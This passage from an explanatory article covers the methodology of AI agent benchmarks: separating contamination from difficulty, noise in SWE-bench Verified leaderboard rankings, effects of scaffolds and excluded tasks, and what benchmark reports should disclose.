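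Generated tasks can add very little evidence, even in large numbers. For a claim about planning, the 19,000 fetching tasks that share one four-step plan count as little more than one task.

### Separate exposure from difficulty

A significant drop may only mean that the fresh tasks are harder. To check, the evaluator can run an agent released before the public tasks appeared. It can't have trained on either set, so any gap in its scores comes from a difference in difficulty or from chance. The figures in this invented example are percentages of tasks solved.

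| Agent | Public tasks | Fresh tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the public tasks appeared | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| Released after the public tasks appeared | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Difficulty accounts for 7 points of the newer agent's 10-point gap, leaving 3 that could come from exposure. With 500 public and 110 fresh tasks, this estimate, called a difference-in-differences, would have a standard error of about 5 points even after pairing the two agents' results. The 95% interval would run from roughly −7 to 13, so the evaluator still couldn't tell whether exposure had any effect.

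The method also assumes that, without exposure, the newer agent would have improved by the same amount on both sets. This is doubtful when one set is much harder. Suppose the odds of success rise sixfold on every task. The score on an easy set would rise from 40% to 80%, while the score on a hard set would rise from 5% to 24%. The gap between the two scores would grow by 21 points without any exposure, so the two sets should be close in difficulty.

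Turkel and colleagues used a version of this method. They had published 46 of their tasks in October 2025 without solutions and 38 in April 2026 with solutions. For nine pairs of models, they measured how the gap in scores between the two sets changed from the older model to the newer one. The average change across four model families was −1.0 point, with an interval from −6.9 to +5.0. They found no consistent sign that exposure had favoured newer models on either set, but an effect of several points remains possible. The test can't detect contamination that both generations of models share. The effects of exposure to the two sets could also cancel out, since the first set had been public for longer and the second had public solutions.

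Another option is to compare tasks from before and after the models' training cut-offs within each level of difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover scientific findings, did this with 40 tasks and found no consistent advantage on the older ones, though the results were very uncertain with so few tasks. One agent averaged 65 on the older easy tasks and 42 on the newer easy ones, but did better on the newer tasks at the other two levels.

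An evaluator can also remove suspected tasks and recalculate the score. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that this lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for models from 2025, and concludes that contamination now matters less. If these are percentages of each model's score, however, the reduction would shrink in a similar way as models improved, even if recall stayed the same. In the simple model of an inflated score, suppose every agent recalls 5% of the tasks. Removing recall lowers the score by almost half for an agent with a true success rate of 5%, but by only about 1% for an agent with a true rate of 80%. Contamination may therefore distort newer models' scores less even if those models have memorised just as much.

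### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Errors in the tests can also determine which agent ranks higher. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the official grades of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified with grades from stricter tests. For the median agent, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that had officially passed.

The tests were more lenient to some agents than to others, which could change the ranking. The rejection rate differed between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours in the top ten were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The stricter grades reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 that hadn't been exactly tied. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours is essentially noise. Better tests did help to identify a leading group, reducing the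 number of agents statistically tied for first from 23 to 5.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reached a similar conclusion without questioning the tests. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs of agents in the top 30 differed significantly. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only 164 tasks separated them. On the full set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, where scores were much further apart, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

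The gaps between newer models on SWE-bench Verified are still hard to interpret. When Vals AI, a testing company, archived its leaderboard for the benchmark in September 2026, the top three models had scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the first and second models were three tasks apart, and the second and third were one task apart.

Dong and colleagues recommend grouping agents into tiers and starting a new tier at the first agent that is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. Two agents in the same tier may still differ in ability, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove they are equal.

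More detailed grading can sometimes separate tied agents without new tasks. Some tests in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench measure how fast the agent's program runs, then record only whether it beat a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks with such measurements and kept the numbers. On one task that three models always passed, one model's typical program was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' programs were typically 1.3 times as fast. Only about a fifth of Terminal-Bench tasks have such a measurement, and the researchers found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

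### What to disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (May 2026) after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and neither gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored papers on how fully each described the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure, giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1.

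Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on ordinary language-model benchmarks averaged 0.66. The scaffold item applied only to the agent papers, but leaving it out lowers their average slightly, to 0.36, so it doesn't explain the gap. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact contents of the test environment. These figures come from one auditor's review of twelve papers, some several years old, so they may not represent current practice.

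The audit also deliberately left out contamination, so a paper could earn full marks for a test whose answers the model had memorised. The table therefore adds the information readers need to judge whether the model might have seen the test before.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Exact versions, run dates, prompt, tools and limits on steps, time and tokens |
| Task version | Benchmark release, number of tasks, version of the grading code and an identifier for the exact environment |
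| Seeds and runs | Generator seeds, number of runs per task and how the evaluator combined them |
| Network access | Sites the agent could reach, and whether the project's history included later commits |
| Excluded tasks | Their IDs, the reasons, and the score with and without them |
| Leak checks | Methods, number of suspect runs and how the evaluator re-scored them |
| Uncertainty and cost | Standard error, number of repositories or templates, tokens and money spent |

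A score can be almost impossible to interpret without details of the scaffold. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Verified varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, and that which of two scaffolds gave the higher score could depend on the model. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed amount. Only 46% of the leaderboard's entries identified a single model in a usable way. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models scored between 4% and 25% higher in OpenAI's own scaffold than in a plainer one.

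Excluding tasks can change a score as much as a new model release does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the others don't work reliably on its systems, and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. An agent that solves 350 of 477 tasks scores 73.4%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 70.0% to 74.6%. Turkel and colleagues set a good example by naming the four tasks they dropped and explaining why. They also report that an agent that does nothing passes five of the tasks they kept.

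Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes task review results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks and a second score on a cleaner part of the benchmark. He points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each SWE-Bench Pro task it audited, so others can't recalculate their scores without the broken tasks. He wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without describing the tasks.

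Shao and colleagues recommend keeping the task specification, trajectory, submitted work and grader output for each run. A reviewer can then check whether an answer the agent found earned credit.

Publishing everything can conflict with keeping tasks out of training. A published trajectory may contain the task and a working solution, and a published seed lets anyone recreate a generated task. For a test still in use, the evaluator can publish the methods, counts and standard errors immediately, show the full records to an independent auditor, and release the tasks and seeds after retiring them.
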